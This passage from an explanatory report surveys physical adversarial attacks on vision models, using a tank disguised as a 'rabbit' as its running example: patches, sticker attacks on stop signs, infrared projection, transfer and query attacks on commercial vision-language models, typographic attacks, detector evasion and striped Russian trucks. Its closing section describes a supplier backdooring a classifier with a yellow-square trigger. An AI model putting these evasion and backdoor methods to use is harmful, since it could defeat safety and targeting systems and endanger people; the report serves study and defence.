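| Test | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures, simulated views | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 patterned objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle", 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso", 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

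The classifier labelled the plain versions of both printed objects correctly every time. The turtle and the baseball show that one fixed pattern can produce a chosen label from many directions, but two objects are too few to give a general success rate, and results for the simulated objects varied a great deal. Both patterns covered the object's entire surface, so they are closer to camouflage for a whole vehicle than to a sticker.

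Averaging over a wider range of changes requires a more visible pattern. Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern must be altered more visibly to survive rotation, shifting and resizing than to survive only rotation of up to 30 degrees. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested how much averaging helps by placing patches in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. Patches made without averaging almost never worked away from the view they were designed for. Averaging over mild random changes helped a little and over strong ones helped a lot, but even stronger changes brought no consistent further gain.

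Among the random changes, rotation, perspective, shifting and resizing produced nearly all of the benefit. Patches prepared only for blur, noise and image compression, or only for a poorer camera, almost always failed. Perhaps this is because a change of viewpoint moves the whole pattern across the network's input, whereas mild blur leaves most of it in place.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

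The program may choose colours that a printer can't produce. Eykholt and colleagues discourage this with a penalty called the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had introduced for patterned spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the program measures its distance from every colour on a list of printable ones and multiplies these distances together. It then adds up the products:

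NPS = sum, over colours c in the pattern, of [product, over printable colours q, of |c − q|].

Suppose a printer can make only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the penalty for a pattern value is the product of its distances from them. A value of 0.5 matches one of the greys exactly, so its penalty is 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0. A value of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024. Gradient descent on this penalty tends to pull colours towards the nearest printable one.

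A second penalty, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 scores 1, although both have the same amount of black and white. The penalty therefore favours broad areas of colour. These should photograph better than fine alternating dots, which merge into grey when several fall on one camera pixel.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, used total variation for patches that follow the outer edge of a road sign and leave its symbol clear. They kept colour values between 32 and 223, on a scale from 0 to 255, because printers reproduce very dark and very bright colours poorly. In tests on image files, their best success rates against four sign classifiers ranged from 80 to 92 per cent. These rates count any wrong label as a success, because their program only lowered the score of the correct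 sign.

It isn't clear how much either penalty helps. Yuan and Zhang varied the weight on printability from zero to five times its usual value and saw almost no difference in the range of views from which the patches worked. Greater smoothness brought small gains. However, they inserted digital patterns into reconstructed scenes, so printing never altered the colours. Their comparison therefore didn't test whether the printability penalty makes a printed patch work better, which is its purpose.

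### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues combined these methods to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They looked for a change d that minimises

λ × size of (m d) + NPS + the average, over photographs x, of loss(x + T(m d), target label).

Here m is the mask, and T moves and tilts the change to match the sign in each photograph. The set included real photographs of signs at various distances and angles, and the program altered the brightness and cropping of some. Eykholt and colleagues argue that real photographs capture effects that a simulation may leave out.

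They placed the stickers in two stages. First they let the mask cover the whole sign and penalised the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to leave most pixels unchanged. The remaining changes clustered in a few places, presumably where the classifier was most sensitive. They then drew a mask of sticker shapes over those places and recomputed the pattern.

One design was a poster of a complete stop sign with subtle changes all over it. Another imitated graffiti, with the words "LOVE" and "HATE" on the sign. The third was a set of black and white blocks that could pass for abstract street art. The researchers also faded the arrow on a right-turn sign. They attacked two classifiers, one trained on 17 kinds of American sign and the other on German signs with American stop signs added. For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60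 degrees to the side. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the unaltered sign correctly from the same position.

| Marking | Classifier | Target label | Stationary tests | From a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a stop sign | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | not tested |
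| Art stickers on a stop sign | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Art stickers on a stop sign | German signs | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Faded arrow on a right-turn sign | American signs | Stop | 73.33% | not tested |

Some of the successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the art stickers gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 against 0.31 for "Stop". All five failures of the graffiti stickers came at 5 or 10 feet, and they worked at every position from 15 to 40 feet. The cropping helps explain this pattern. The experimenters cropped each picture by hand to make the sign fill the classifier's input, so the stickers became less sharp with distance but took up no less of the picture. When the experimenters cropped semi-randomly instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the art stickers' success fell from 100 to 70 per cent on the American classifier and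 from 80 to 60 per cent on the German one.

The tank's owner also faces a harder task in one respect, because these classifiers chose among a few dozen signs at most, while an ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels. Eykholt and colleagues also tested stickers on two household objects against an ImageNet classifier. It labelled a microwave oven with a sticker on it "phone" from nine of ten positions, and a coffee mug with a sticker on it "cash machine" from ten of fourteen. The mug sticker worked from every position up to 20 inches away, but from only two of the six positions at 24 inches or more.

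### Patterns that people overlook

Stickers and bright patches can attract attention, even if passers-by take them for graffiti. Dutta and Zhang tried to make a patch that people wouldn't notice. Their program looks for a region that matters to the classifier but where busy texture would hide a change. It starts from the photograph's own pixels in that region and raises or lowers a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount, which mainly changes its brightness and keeps its basic colour. The loss penalises changes more heavily in smooth areas, where people notice them more easily. The program stops when the classifier's confidence in the target label reaches 90 per cent, or after 1,000 steps.

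The attack used a patch of 84 by 84 pixels, covering 14 per cent of the picture, and made four ImageNet classifiers output "toaster" in 99.1 to 99.6 per cent of cases. Dutta and Zhang then showed altered and unaltered pictures side by side to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The viewers identified the altered picture in 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 94.5 per cent for a simpler method that limited each pixel's change to 16 levels.

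The experiment also casts doubt on salience as a general explanation of why patches work. Dutta and Zhang mapped which parts of each picture contributed most to its label. In about 70 per cent of their altered pictures, the most important point lay outside the patch. For ResNet-50 the figure was only 54 per cent. Brown and colleagues may still be right about their own garish patch, but a patch evidently doesn't have to dominate the picture to change the label. This is a problem for defences that look for suspiciously influential regions. Six defences that try to find or clean away patches stopped at most 21 per cent of these attacks.

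These patterns would not work as invisible markings on a tank, because each suited one photograph and depended on small brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, which printing and a change of view would disturb. For their printed test, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker, accepted any wrong label, and photographed five kinds of object from five viewpoints each. The success rate was 70 per cent, but the task was much easier than the digital one.

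Near-infrared light can also hide a pattern, because people can't see it but many cameras record it unless a filter blocks it. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected patterns of this light onto road signs. The signs looked normal to a person, but the camera recorded patches of altered colour. They computed the patterns without the classifier's weights, by trying random rearrangements of square blocks and keeping those that raised the target's probability. They also averaged over views, as Athalye and colleagues had done, and allowed for errors in aligning the pattern with the sign.

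Indoors, in moderate light (about 1,000 lux) and with the camera in a standard position, all ten patterns for each pair of signs produced the chosen label. Outdoors, eight to ten of them did. When the camera was in a car moving at 10 or 30 kilometres an hour, the chosen label appeared in 84.5 to 99.4 per cent of frames. The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter and a light source close to the object, so it suits a fixed sign better than a moving tank.

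Ordinary adversarial training gave limited protection, reducing how often simulated patterns produced any wrong label from 95 to 63 per cent. Zimmer and colleagues had more success with a detector built for such patterns, which scored up to 99 per cent on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms.

### Patches whose effect depends on context

A printed patch normally works all the time, on every classifier that processes an image of it, which makes it easier to discover. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, designed patches that are meant to do nothing until the surroundings change. Under normal light, the classifier should label the patched sign correctly. Under light of one colour it should output one wrong label, and under another colour a different one. A nearby object, such as a traffic cone, can also trigger a wrong label.

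The program computes the patch by minimizing the sum of several losses. One is low when the classifier gives the correct label under normal conditions, and each of the others is low when a particular light or object produces its assigned label. Jiang and colleagues offer a proof that a suitable patch exists, based on the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum. But that theorem guarantees only a best patch, which might still fail at some of its tasks. Their more informative argument is that a patch with several tasks must lie in the overlap of the sets of patches that achieve each task, and this overlap can only shrink as they add tasks.

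The experiments fit that argument. In tests on five road-sign classifiers, using image files with simulated coloured light, the patches produced each wrong label in 80 to 100 per cent of cases, but met all the conditions together in only 62 to 96 per cent. The patches were not reliably dormant either. Without the coloured light, the classifiers labelled the patched signs correctly in 70 to 100 per cent of cases. Jiang and colleagues also printed a patch meant to stop an object detector, which locates objects as well as labelling them, from finding a stop sign when a traffic cone stood nearby. With one detector, moving the cone away from the sign reduced the patch's success rate from 95.5 to 51.5 per cent.

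The coloured light or the cone acts much like a backdoor trigger, even though nobody has tampered with the classifier. If a sign's label changes when a cone appears, an investigator can't conclude from that alone that somebody planted the behaviour.

### Distance, angle and light

A single success rate doesn't show which viewpoints a marking works from. Yuan and Zhang set out to map this for fixed patches. They designed each patch from one view to make the classifier produce a chosen label. They then photographed a scene from many directions, reconstructed it in three dimensions, attached the patch to the object in the reconstruction, and rendered the result from new viewpoints. To check the method, they printed the same patches, fixed them to seven real objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 300 photographs of each scene.

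The printed patches succeeded in 45.26 per cent of the photographs. The table compares this rate with two predictions, one from the reconstructed scene and one from the common shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it in.

| Distance | Angle from straight ahead | Printed patch | Flat pasting | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
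| under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

Close up, the patch stopped working as the camera moved to the side, and tests with flat pasting did not show this at all. Beyond 3 metres, it worked in only a fifth to a quarter of the photographs. The highest success rate was in the row for 1 to 3 metres and 45 degrees or more, so oblique views do not always defeat the patch. The mix of objects may differ from row to row, which would make it hard to separate the effect of angle from the effect of the object.

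Yuan and Zhang report 99.3 per cent agreement between the reconstruction and the real photographs, but that figure compares only the two overall averages. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overstated the rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. Flat pasting gave a lower rate than the printed patch in six of the table's eight rows, so a digital test sets an upper limit on physical success only if it represents the views correctly. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* makes the common assumption that digital results set this limit, on the grounds that errors in making and photographing the marking can only hurt the attacker.

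They then tested patches covering 20 per cent of an object in reconstructions of 59 other scenes, with 2,457 views of each. The patches worked most often near the view used to design them, and their success rate fell sharply as the camera moved round the object, up, down or away. Rolling the camera about its own axis had less effect because the patch stays the same size and shape in the picture. Larger patches worked more often but failed in the same kinds of view. Round and square patches worked about equally well.

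Surrounding light also limits how well markings work, most clearly when they are projected. In simulations by Zimmer and colleagues, infrared patterns projected on German stop signs made the classifier see a chosen speed limit in 76 per cent of cases at 10 lux, 69 per cent at 2,000 and 57 per cent at 3,000, but only 15 per cent at 4,000 and 1 per cent at 5,000, where the surrounding light was too bright for the projection to show up clearly. Direct sunlight is many times brighter than 5,000 lux. Paint, by contrast, needs light to be visible, and shadow, glare or mud can change its colours by more than the program allowed for.

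For the tank, distance is probably the most serious obstacle. Suppose that a 7-metre tank spans 100 of the 224 pixels across the classifier's input. Each metre then covers about 14 pixels, and a marking 50 centimetres wide covers about 7. A square of 7 by 7 pixels is about 0.1 per cent of the picture and contains 147 values. By the same arithmetic as before, it can shift the margin by about

147 × 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 1.5,

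which is far short of the 10 needed in the example. Any detail smaller than 7 centimetres blends into its surroundings, so an intricate pattern becomes a few dozen blocks of averaged colour.

Dutta and Zhang's success rate passed 90 per cent when the patch covered 4 per cent of the picture. At this distance, such a patch would have to be about 3 metres square, and few tanks are that tall. If another program first cropped the picture so that the tank filled its width, a patch 1.4 metres across would cover the same share. But cropping can't restore detail that the camera didn't record, and the attacker may not know how the enemy's software crops its pictures.

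Distance weakens a planted trigger such as the plain yellow square much less, because averaging neighboring yellow areas still gives yellow. The builder can also include small, distant yellow squares in the training pictures.

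## Markings made without the weights, and trials on vehicles

Most of the researchers mentioned so far had the weights of the classifier they attacked. A tank's owner usually won't have the weights of the enemy's classifier, and without them can't calculate the gradient or test a pattern on a private copy before painting it on the tank.

An attacker without the classifier's weights can calculate the gradient on a different network and hope that the marking works on both, which researchers call transfer. If the attacker can submit test images to the classifier, they can instead estimate the gradient from its outputs. Transfer lowers the success rate, while estimation can keep it high but requires many test images.

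### Transfer from another network

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the marking on a surrogate network whose weights they have, then uses it against the enemy's network. They compute it with the usual methods, such as projected gradient descent. Ilyas and colleagues argued that this can work because networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same faint patterns.

A surrogate that closely resembles the enemy's network should give the best results, and the attacker may be able to find one. Developers often adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch, as Kwik (2024) notes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a study of how the laws of war apply to such countermeasures. If an army built its classifier from a public network such as ResNet-50, the public version is an obvious surrogate.

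A pattern computed on only one surrogate may depend on quirks of that network, so attackers usually average the gradient over several surrogates, just as they average it over camera views. A change that helps on every surrogate is more likely to help on a network the attacker has never seen.

An attack that aims for a particular wrong label transfers less well than one that aims for any wrong label, because a change that produces "wood rabbit" on the surrogate may produce a different wrong label on the enemy's network. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) measured both kinds of success on Claude 3.5, a commercial model, using three surrogates. The altered pictures disrupted the model's recognition in 67 per cent of cases but produced the chosen content in only 26 per cent. For an earlier method, M-Attack, the figures were 52 and 7 per cent.

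### Attacks on commercial vision-language models

Claude 3.5 is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. Part of it, the image encoder, turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, and a language model writes the answer from these. There is no fixed list of labels and so no logit for "wood rabbit" to raise. The attacker picks a target picture instead, such as a photograph of a rabbit, and looks for a small change d that gives the tank's picture similar features on every surrogate:

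minimise, over changes d within e: the sum over surrogates of [distance between features(x + d) and features(target picture)].

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five public surrogates, including three versions of CLIP. Their program matches the features that summarise the whole altered picture with those of the target picture. It also sorts the features of small regions into ten groups and matches these with similar groups in the target. Groups with no good counterpart count for less, because forcing a match might only exploit a coincidence in one surrogate. The program varies the brightness and colour balance at random as it works. It takes 300 steps of one level each, and no pixel value may change by more than 16 levels overall.

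They tested the attack on 1,000 pairs of pictures. Each commercial model described the altered picture and the target picture in at most 25 words, and another model, GPT-4o, rated how similar the two descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. The table compares some of the results with those of MPCAttack, an earlier method.

| Model attacked | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
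|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The new method's success rate averaged 75.0 per cent on six commercial models and 66.7 per cent on five more recent ones, which Jia and colleagues tested in August 2026. With the weights, Carlini and Wagner forced the chosen label on every picture, and Dutta and Zhang did so on about 99 per cent. Without the weights, the best current attack therefore seems to lose between a quarter and a third of its success, and older attacks lose much more. M-Attack averaged 34.8 per cent on the first six models, and one method from the comparison, COA, reached 0.1 per cent.

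The comparison with white-box attacks is only rough. Carlini and Wagner needed an exact label from a list of 1,000, whereas Jia and colleagues could count a description as a success if it shared the target's main subject. Jia and colleagues also allowed larger changes than many white-box tests do.

The scoring rule also makes a large difference. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports that M-Attack succeeded on 65 per cent of pictures with GPT-4o, 34 per cent with GPT-5-mini and 42 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The first figure is not directly comparable with the 34.8 per cent average that Jia and colleagues found for the same method, because *DarkLLM* must have counted similarity scores below 0.5 as successes. If 65 per cent of the pictures had scored at least 0.5, the average score would be at least 0.325, but *DarkLLM* gives it as 0.31. The fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini is more informative because both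 figures come from the same test, and it suggests that some newer models are harder targets.

Other work supports this account of the surrogate's role. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found plain transfer less effective on commercial models than on public ones, and attributed this to a larger difference between surrogate and victim. Its remedy was again to use several surrogates and vary the input. A single surrogate is sometimes enough for a modest change of label. In a small trial, *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) altered pictures of cats so that Florence-2, a public model, reported dogs, and GPT-4V made the same mistake on those pictures.

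All these attacks altered image files with faint noise, which a painter couldn't reproduce on a tank. Jia and colleagues tested how well the noise survives simple processing, using 100 pairs of pictures. JPEG compression lowered the average success rate from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent. A filter that replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine around it lowered the rate to 60.5 per cent. Photographing paint from a distance would destroy far more detail than either. The experiments show that commercial models share weaknesses with public ones, but a painted marking would have to exploit those weaknesses with much coarser patterns.

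Patches are closer to what a tank crew could use. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates near 100 per cent for targeted patches and describes the attack as black-box, but the results are best treated as white-box. The loss that trains the patch generator includes the probability that the attacked classifier gives the target label, and the program reduces that loss by gradient descent, which requires the classifier's gradient or an estimate of it.

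Their tests of position matter more to an outsider. A patch covering about 8 per cent of the picture made ResNet-50 output the chosen label 99.98 per cent of the time where the program had placed it, 50.52 per cent at the centre of the picture, and 8.73 per cent at a random spot. Some networks were less sensitive to position, and on ViT-B/16 the rate at a random spot was still 87.91 per cent. A crew that paints a patch on a hull can't choose where the patch will appear in the enemy's picture, so it would have to average over positions while computing the pattern.

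### Estimating the gradient from answers

A query attack works on the enemy's classifier itself, using only the outputs it returns for submitted pictures. The most obvious method is to raise one pixel value slightly, submit the picture, and note how the target's probability changes. Repeating this for every value takes 150,528 queries, plus one for the original picture. That gives the gradient for a single step, so an attack of 40 steps would need more than 6 million queries.

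Using random patterns takes far fewer queries. The program adds a faint random pattern to the picture and records the probability of "wood rabbit", then subtracts the same pattern from the original and records the probability again. If the two probabilities are 0.022 and 0.018, adding the pattern helps, so the program moves the picture a little in that direction. If they are reversed, it moves the picture in the opposite direction. With fifty such patterns, which take 100 queries, the program can estimate a rough gradient by averaging the patterns, weighting each by the difference it made.

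In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this method to make an ImageNet classifier give labels they had chosen. They succeeded on about 99 per cent of pictures, with a median of between 11,000 and 12,000 queries. A query attack with enough access can therefore do nearly as well as one that uses the weights.

The attack becomes much slower if the classifier returns only its top label, because most small changes to a picture of a tank leave the label as "tank" and the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker can instead start with a picture of a rabbit and change it step by step into the picture of the tank, checking that the label stays "wood rabbit". Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues needed a median of about 2.7 million queries to do this.

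A coarse marking has fewer values to estimate. A pattern of ten by ten coloured blocks has only 300, and Zimmer and colleagues found their infrared block patterns by a simple search of this kind. But averaging over views requires more queries, because the attacker has to submit each candidate pattern from many angles.

For a military classifier, the harder problem is being able to query it at all. A commercial service will classify thousands of images for a fee, though its owner may notice that they are nearly identical. An enemy can't query an army's targeting software without capturing a working drone. But a drone that classifies images on board must contain the weights, and if they aren't well protected, the captor can extract them and has no need for queries.

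### Words written on the object

Written words can mislead some models. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) photographed an apple with a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" stuck to it. CLIP had correctly identified the plain apple as a Granny Smith, but with the label attached it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7 per cent. The researchers called this a typographic attack. The attacker needs neither the model's weights nor queries to it, and chooses the wrong label by writing it down.

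The weakness comes from CLIP's training, which rewards it for giving a picture and its caption similar features. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop front or the title on a book cover, so a network that can read does better at this task. To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a short caption for each label and picks the label whose caption has features most similar to the picture's.

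Small changes in similarity can reverse a confident label. In an invented example, a photograph of a tank has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a tank" and 0.22 to "a photo of a rabbit". CLIP multiplies these by about 100 before applying softmax, so the logits are 28 and 22, and "tank" gets a probability of 99.8 per cent. Suppose that painting "RABBIT" on the hull in large letters lowers the first similarity to 0.25 and raises the second to 0.27. The logits become 25 and 27, and "rabbit" gets a probability of 88 per cent.

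An ordinary ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50 is far less likely to learn to read than a model trained on captions. Each of its training pictures has one of 1,000 labels instead of a caption, and the word "rabbit" rarely appears beside a rabbit. Painting "rabbit" on a tank would probably affect the classifier's output little more than any other lettering would.

Modern vision-language models often have a CLIP-type image encoder, so they may share the weakness. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCAM* with 1,162 photographs of objects beside misleading handwritten words. The words caused many mistakes in vision-language models, especially those with vulnerable encoders, but those with a larger language model were harder to mislead. This makes sense, because a capable model can correctly report that it sees an apple with a note reading "iPod" on it. CLIP can't give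 that answer when it must pick one caption from a list, and neither can a vision-language model when the user asks for a single word.

Written words also have to stay legible. On the 7-metre tank that spans 100 pixels, letters half a metre high would be 7 pixels tall, close to the smallest size that can be read. A person checking the picture would find the word odd but might not guess its purpose.

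### Hiding from a detector instead of changing the label

Most software that searches for vehicles uses an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box separately. The classifiers described so far give one label to the whole picture, which is of little use when a drone's camera shows a road, some trees and three trucks.

A common version of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, takes 8,400 candidate boxes in every picture and scores how likely each one is to contain each kind of object on its list. It drops every box whose highest score is below a threshold, so a detector, unlike a plain classifier, can report nothing. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap on the same object, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

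This makes it easier for an attacker to hide a truck than to rename it. To rename it, a marking has to keep at least one box above the threshold, raise the wrong label in that box, and lower "truck" in every competing box, whereas hiding it only requires lowering scores. If 30 boxes overlap the truck and the threshold is 0.25, all 30 must end up below 0.25, so the program usually lowers the highest score until another box has a higher one. Hiding the truck also serves its owner as well as a false label would, which is probably why most research on vehicles has pursued hiding.

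Video makes both aims harder. If a marking hides a truck in 90 per cent of frames and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the truck about three times a second. The marking hardly helps if the software raises an alarm after a single detection, but it may work very well if the software waits for five detections in a row. Most studies report success rates averaged over single pictures, which aren't enough to predict whether a marking will prevent an alarm on video.

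In *CAMOU*, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) developed a way to compute a pattern for a whole vehicle without the detector's weights. They painted a simulated car with a repeating pattern and recorded how confidently a detector found it from many positions in a computer-generated landscape. They then trained a second network, a surrogate for the simulator and detector together, to predict the detector's score from the pattern and the view. They used the surrogate's gradient to improve the pattern, tested the new pattern in the simulator, and used the results to improve the surrogate. The method, which combines queries with transfer, lowered the detector's success in the simulation, but the work did not involve real paint, mud or weather.

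Aerial pictures suit flat patches better, because a camera overhead mostly sees roofs, decks and wings. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues studied large military assets that are hard to cover with nets. They added computed patches to aircraft in existing aerial images and found that a patch covering only a small part of an aircraft could hide all of it from a detector. They did not print the patches, so their result is closer to an upper estimate of how well a printed patch would work.

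In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) printed patches for real cars, placing some on the roofs and others on the ground around the cars. A patch on the ground leaves the car unmarked but protects it only while it is parked.

TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes the latest public trial on a road vehicle. Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drove it past a surveillance camera made by Flock, whose products read number plates and identify vehicles. His program had run about 31 million tests on open-source detectors, changing a pattern whenever they still found the object underneath, and he reported patterns that defeated all 11 detectors he tried. He called the car test a success, but as of August 2026 he had not published the video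 or any figures. He was trying to stop the software from finding a car, so even a complete success would not show that a pattern can make it report something else.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks in black and white stripes began to appear on social media. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with fairly straight stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. They resemble the dazzle paint that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's course and speed harder for submarine crews to judge.

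The trucks carry supplies behind the Russian front line, where Ukraine has stepped up its drone attacks. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty on 4 June, said the paint might hide the trucks from Ukrainian drones. Euromaidan Press gave a fuller account of that report in *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), which describes the US-made Hornet, a drone whose software can pick out possible targets before an operator confirms or changes them. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said that a human always authorises the strike.

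Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin gave the most specific explanation of how the paint might work. In Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he said that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the pictures in the classifier's training set. A network that has learned to recognise trucks partly by their plain green panels loses some of the evidence it relies on. In July, Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reported his remark that a model may not recognise a striped truck, because such trucks are unlikely to appear in its training data.

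Judging by the photographs and the experts' comments, nobody calculated these stripes from a gradient, unlike the markings described earlier, and the painters can't choose what label results. The stripes may lower the score for "truck", as snow or an unusual load might. They are more like strong noise than an adversarial patch, so they are probably less effective. But they cover the entire vehicle, and painting them takes only a few tins of paint and no knowledge of the enemy's software.

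Humphreys also expected any one paint job to work only for a short time. Ukrainian developers would need thousands of pictures of painted trucks to retrain their software, after which the Russians could change the pattern and make them retrain it again. The second design may already be such a change. Brave1's spokesperson told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers keep adapting.

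The Russians can probably repaint a truck faster than the Ukrainians can photograph thousands of them for training. But developers can make training pictures by drawing random patterns on computer models of trucks, and a network trained on enough of them might learn to rely on the truck's shape instead of its paint. Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to deal with an endless supply of patterns. A drone could also learn to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned that software trained too heavily on one pattern might react to a similar logo on a civilian vehicle. Her comments appear in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a copy of a France 24 report.

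There is no public measurement of whether the stripes work. A Ukrainian commander, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, said his drones would hit the trucks however the Russians painted them, according to United24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. He gave no figures, and a Ukrainian officer would be unlikely to announce that the paint was working. A Russian military blogger's doubts are more credible because they run against his own side's interest. He thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern software, but said it would have to be tested in combat to know.

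Pictures of burnt-out striped trucks wouldn't settle the question either. They would show that the paint sometimes fails, but drones also miss plain green trucks, and nobody photographs the trucks that drones overlook. A useful test would be to fly the same drone past striped and plain trucks at the same distances and compare how often its software found each. Ukrainian developers could do this with captured vehicles, but they have good reason to keep the result secret.

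The best argument that such measures can work is an earlier case, in which Russian crews began laying old tyres on the wings of parked bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She gave this as an example in a discussion of training data and did not give a failure rate. Tyres also change an aircraft's outline and surface as seen from above, while paint does not change a truck's outline.

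The paint's effect may depend more on the sensor than on the pattern. Newdick and Marijan point out that thermal cameras respond to heat, so paint might make little difference to them. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence institute, said in an interview that the effect depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature (listed in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage*, 2026).

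Distance also limits how well the stripes work. If a 7-metre truck spans 100 pixels, a stripe 30 centimetres wide covers about 4 pixels and is clearly visible. If the truck spans only 23 pixels, the same stripe covers about one, and the black and white begin to merge into grey. At that range the truck would appear in the image as pale but with its usual shape. The paint would therefore work mainly at closer range, where a human operator watching the video would also spot a striped truck much more easily than a green one.

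### Whether the laws of war allow it

Deceiving an enemy's classifier is usually lawful, according to Kwik. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses of war, and Kwik places these markings alongside smokescreens and radar jamming, which also exploit a weakness in enemy equipment. The side that uses the classifier must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions. Responsibility becomes less clear when a marking redirects an attack instead of preventing one. In Kwik's example, a force makes an autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, to draw fire away from its own soldiers. The weapon's owner may have been unable to foresee the error, especially if people can't see the pattern, but the force that made the pattern intended it. He therefore proposes that foreseeable harm should decide whether a marking counts as an attack,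 and whether the main duty to protect civilians passes to the side that made it. By that test, a crew that makes a classifier label its tank a rabbit is using a ruse, because the foreseeable result is that the weapon doesn't fire. A crew that made civilian cars look like tanks to the same classifier could be carrying out an attack, even though the enemy's weapon would fire the shots.

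## A classifier built by the enemy

An army may buy an image classifier for its drones instead of training one, because training takes many labelled pictures, a lot of computing and specialist staff. Suppose the supplier secretly works for the enemy and trains the classifier to label any tank with a yellow square on it as a rabbit. The army tests the classifier on ordinary pictures, finds it accurate and installs it. When the enemy later paints yellow squares on its tanks, the drones classify them as rabbits.

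Gu and colleagues described this arrangement formally. The buyer specifies the network's architecture and sends training pictures, and the supplier sends back the weights. Because the buyer doesn't fully trust the supplier, it measures the network's accuracy on pictures it kept back and accepts the network only if the accuracy reaches a set level. A dishonest supplier therefore needs a network that reaches that level on pictures the supplier has never seen, but gives the wrong label when the trigger is present.

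In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) say that an attacker who carries out the training has "full control". The table shows how this applies to the tank.

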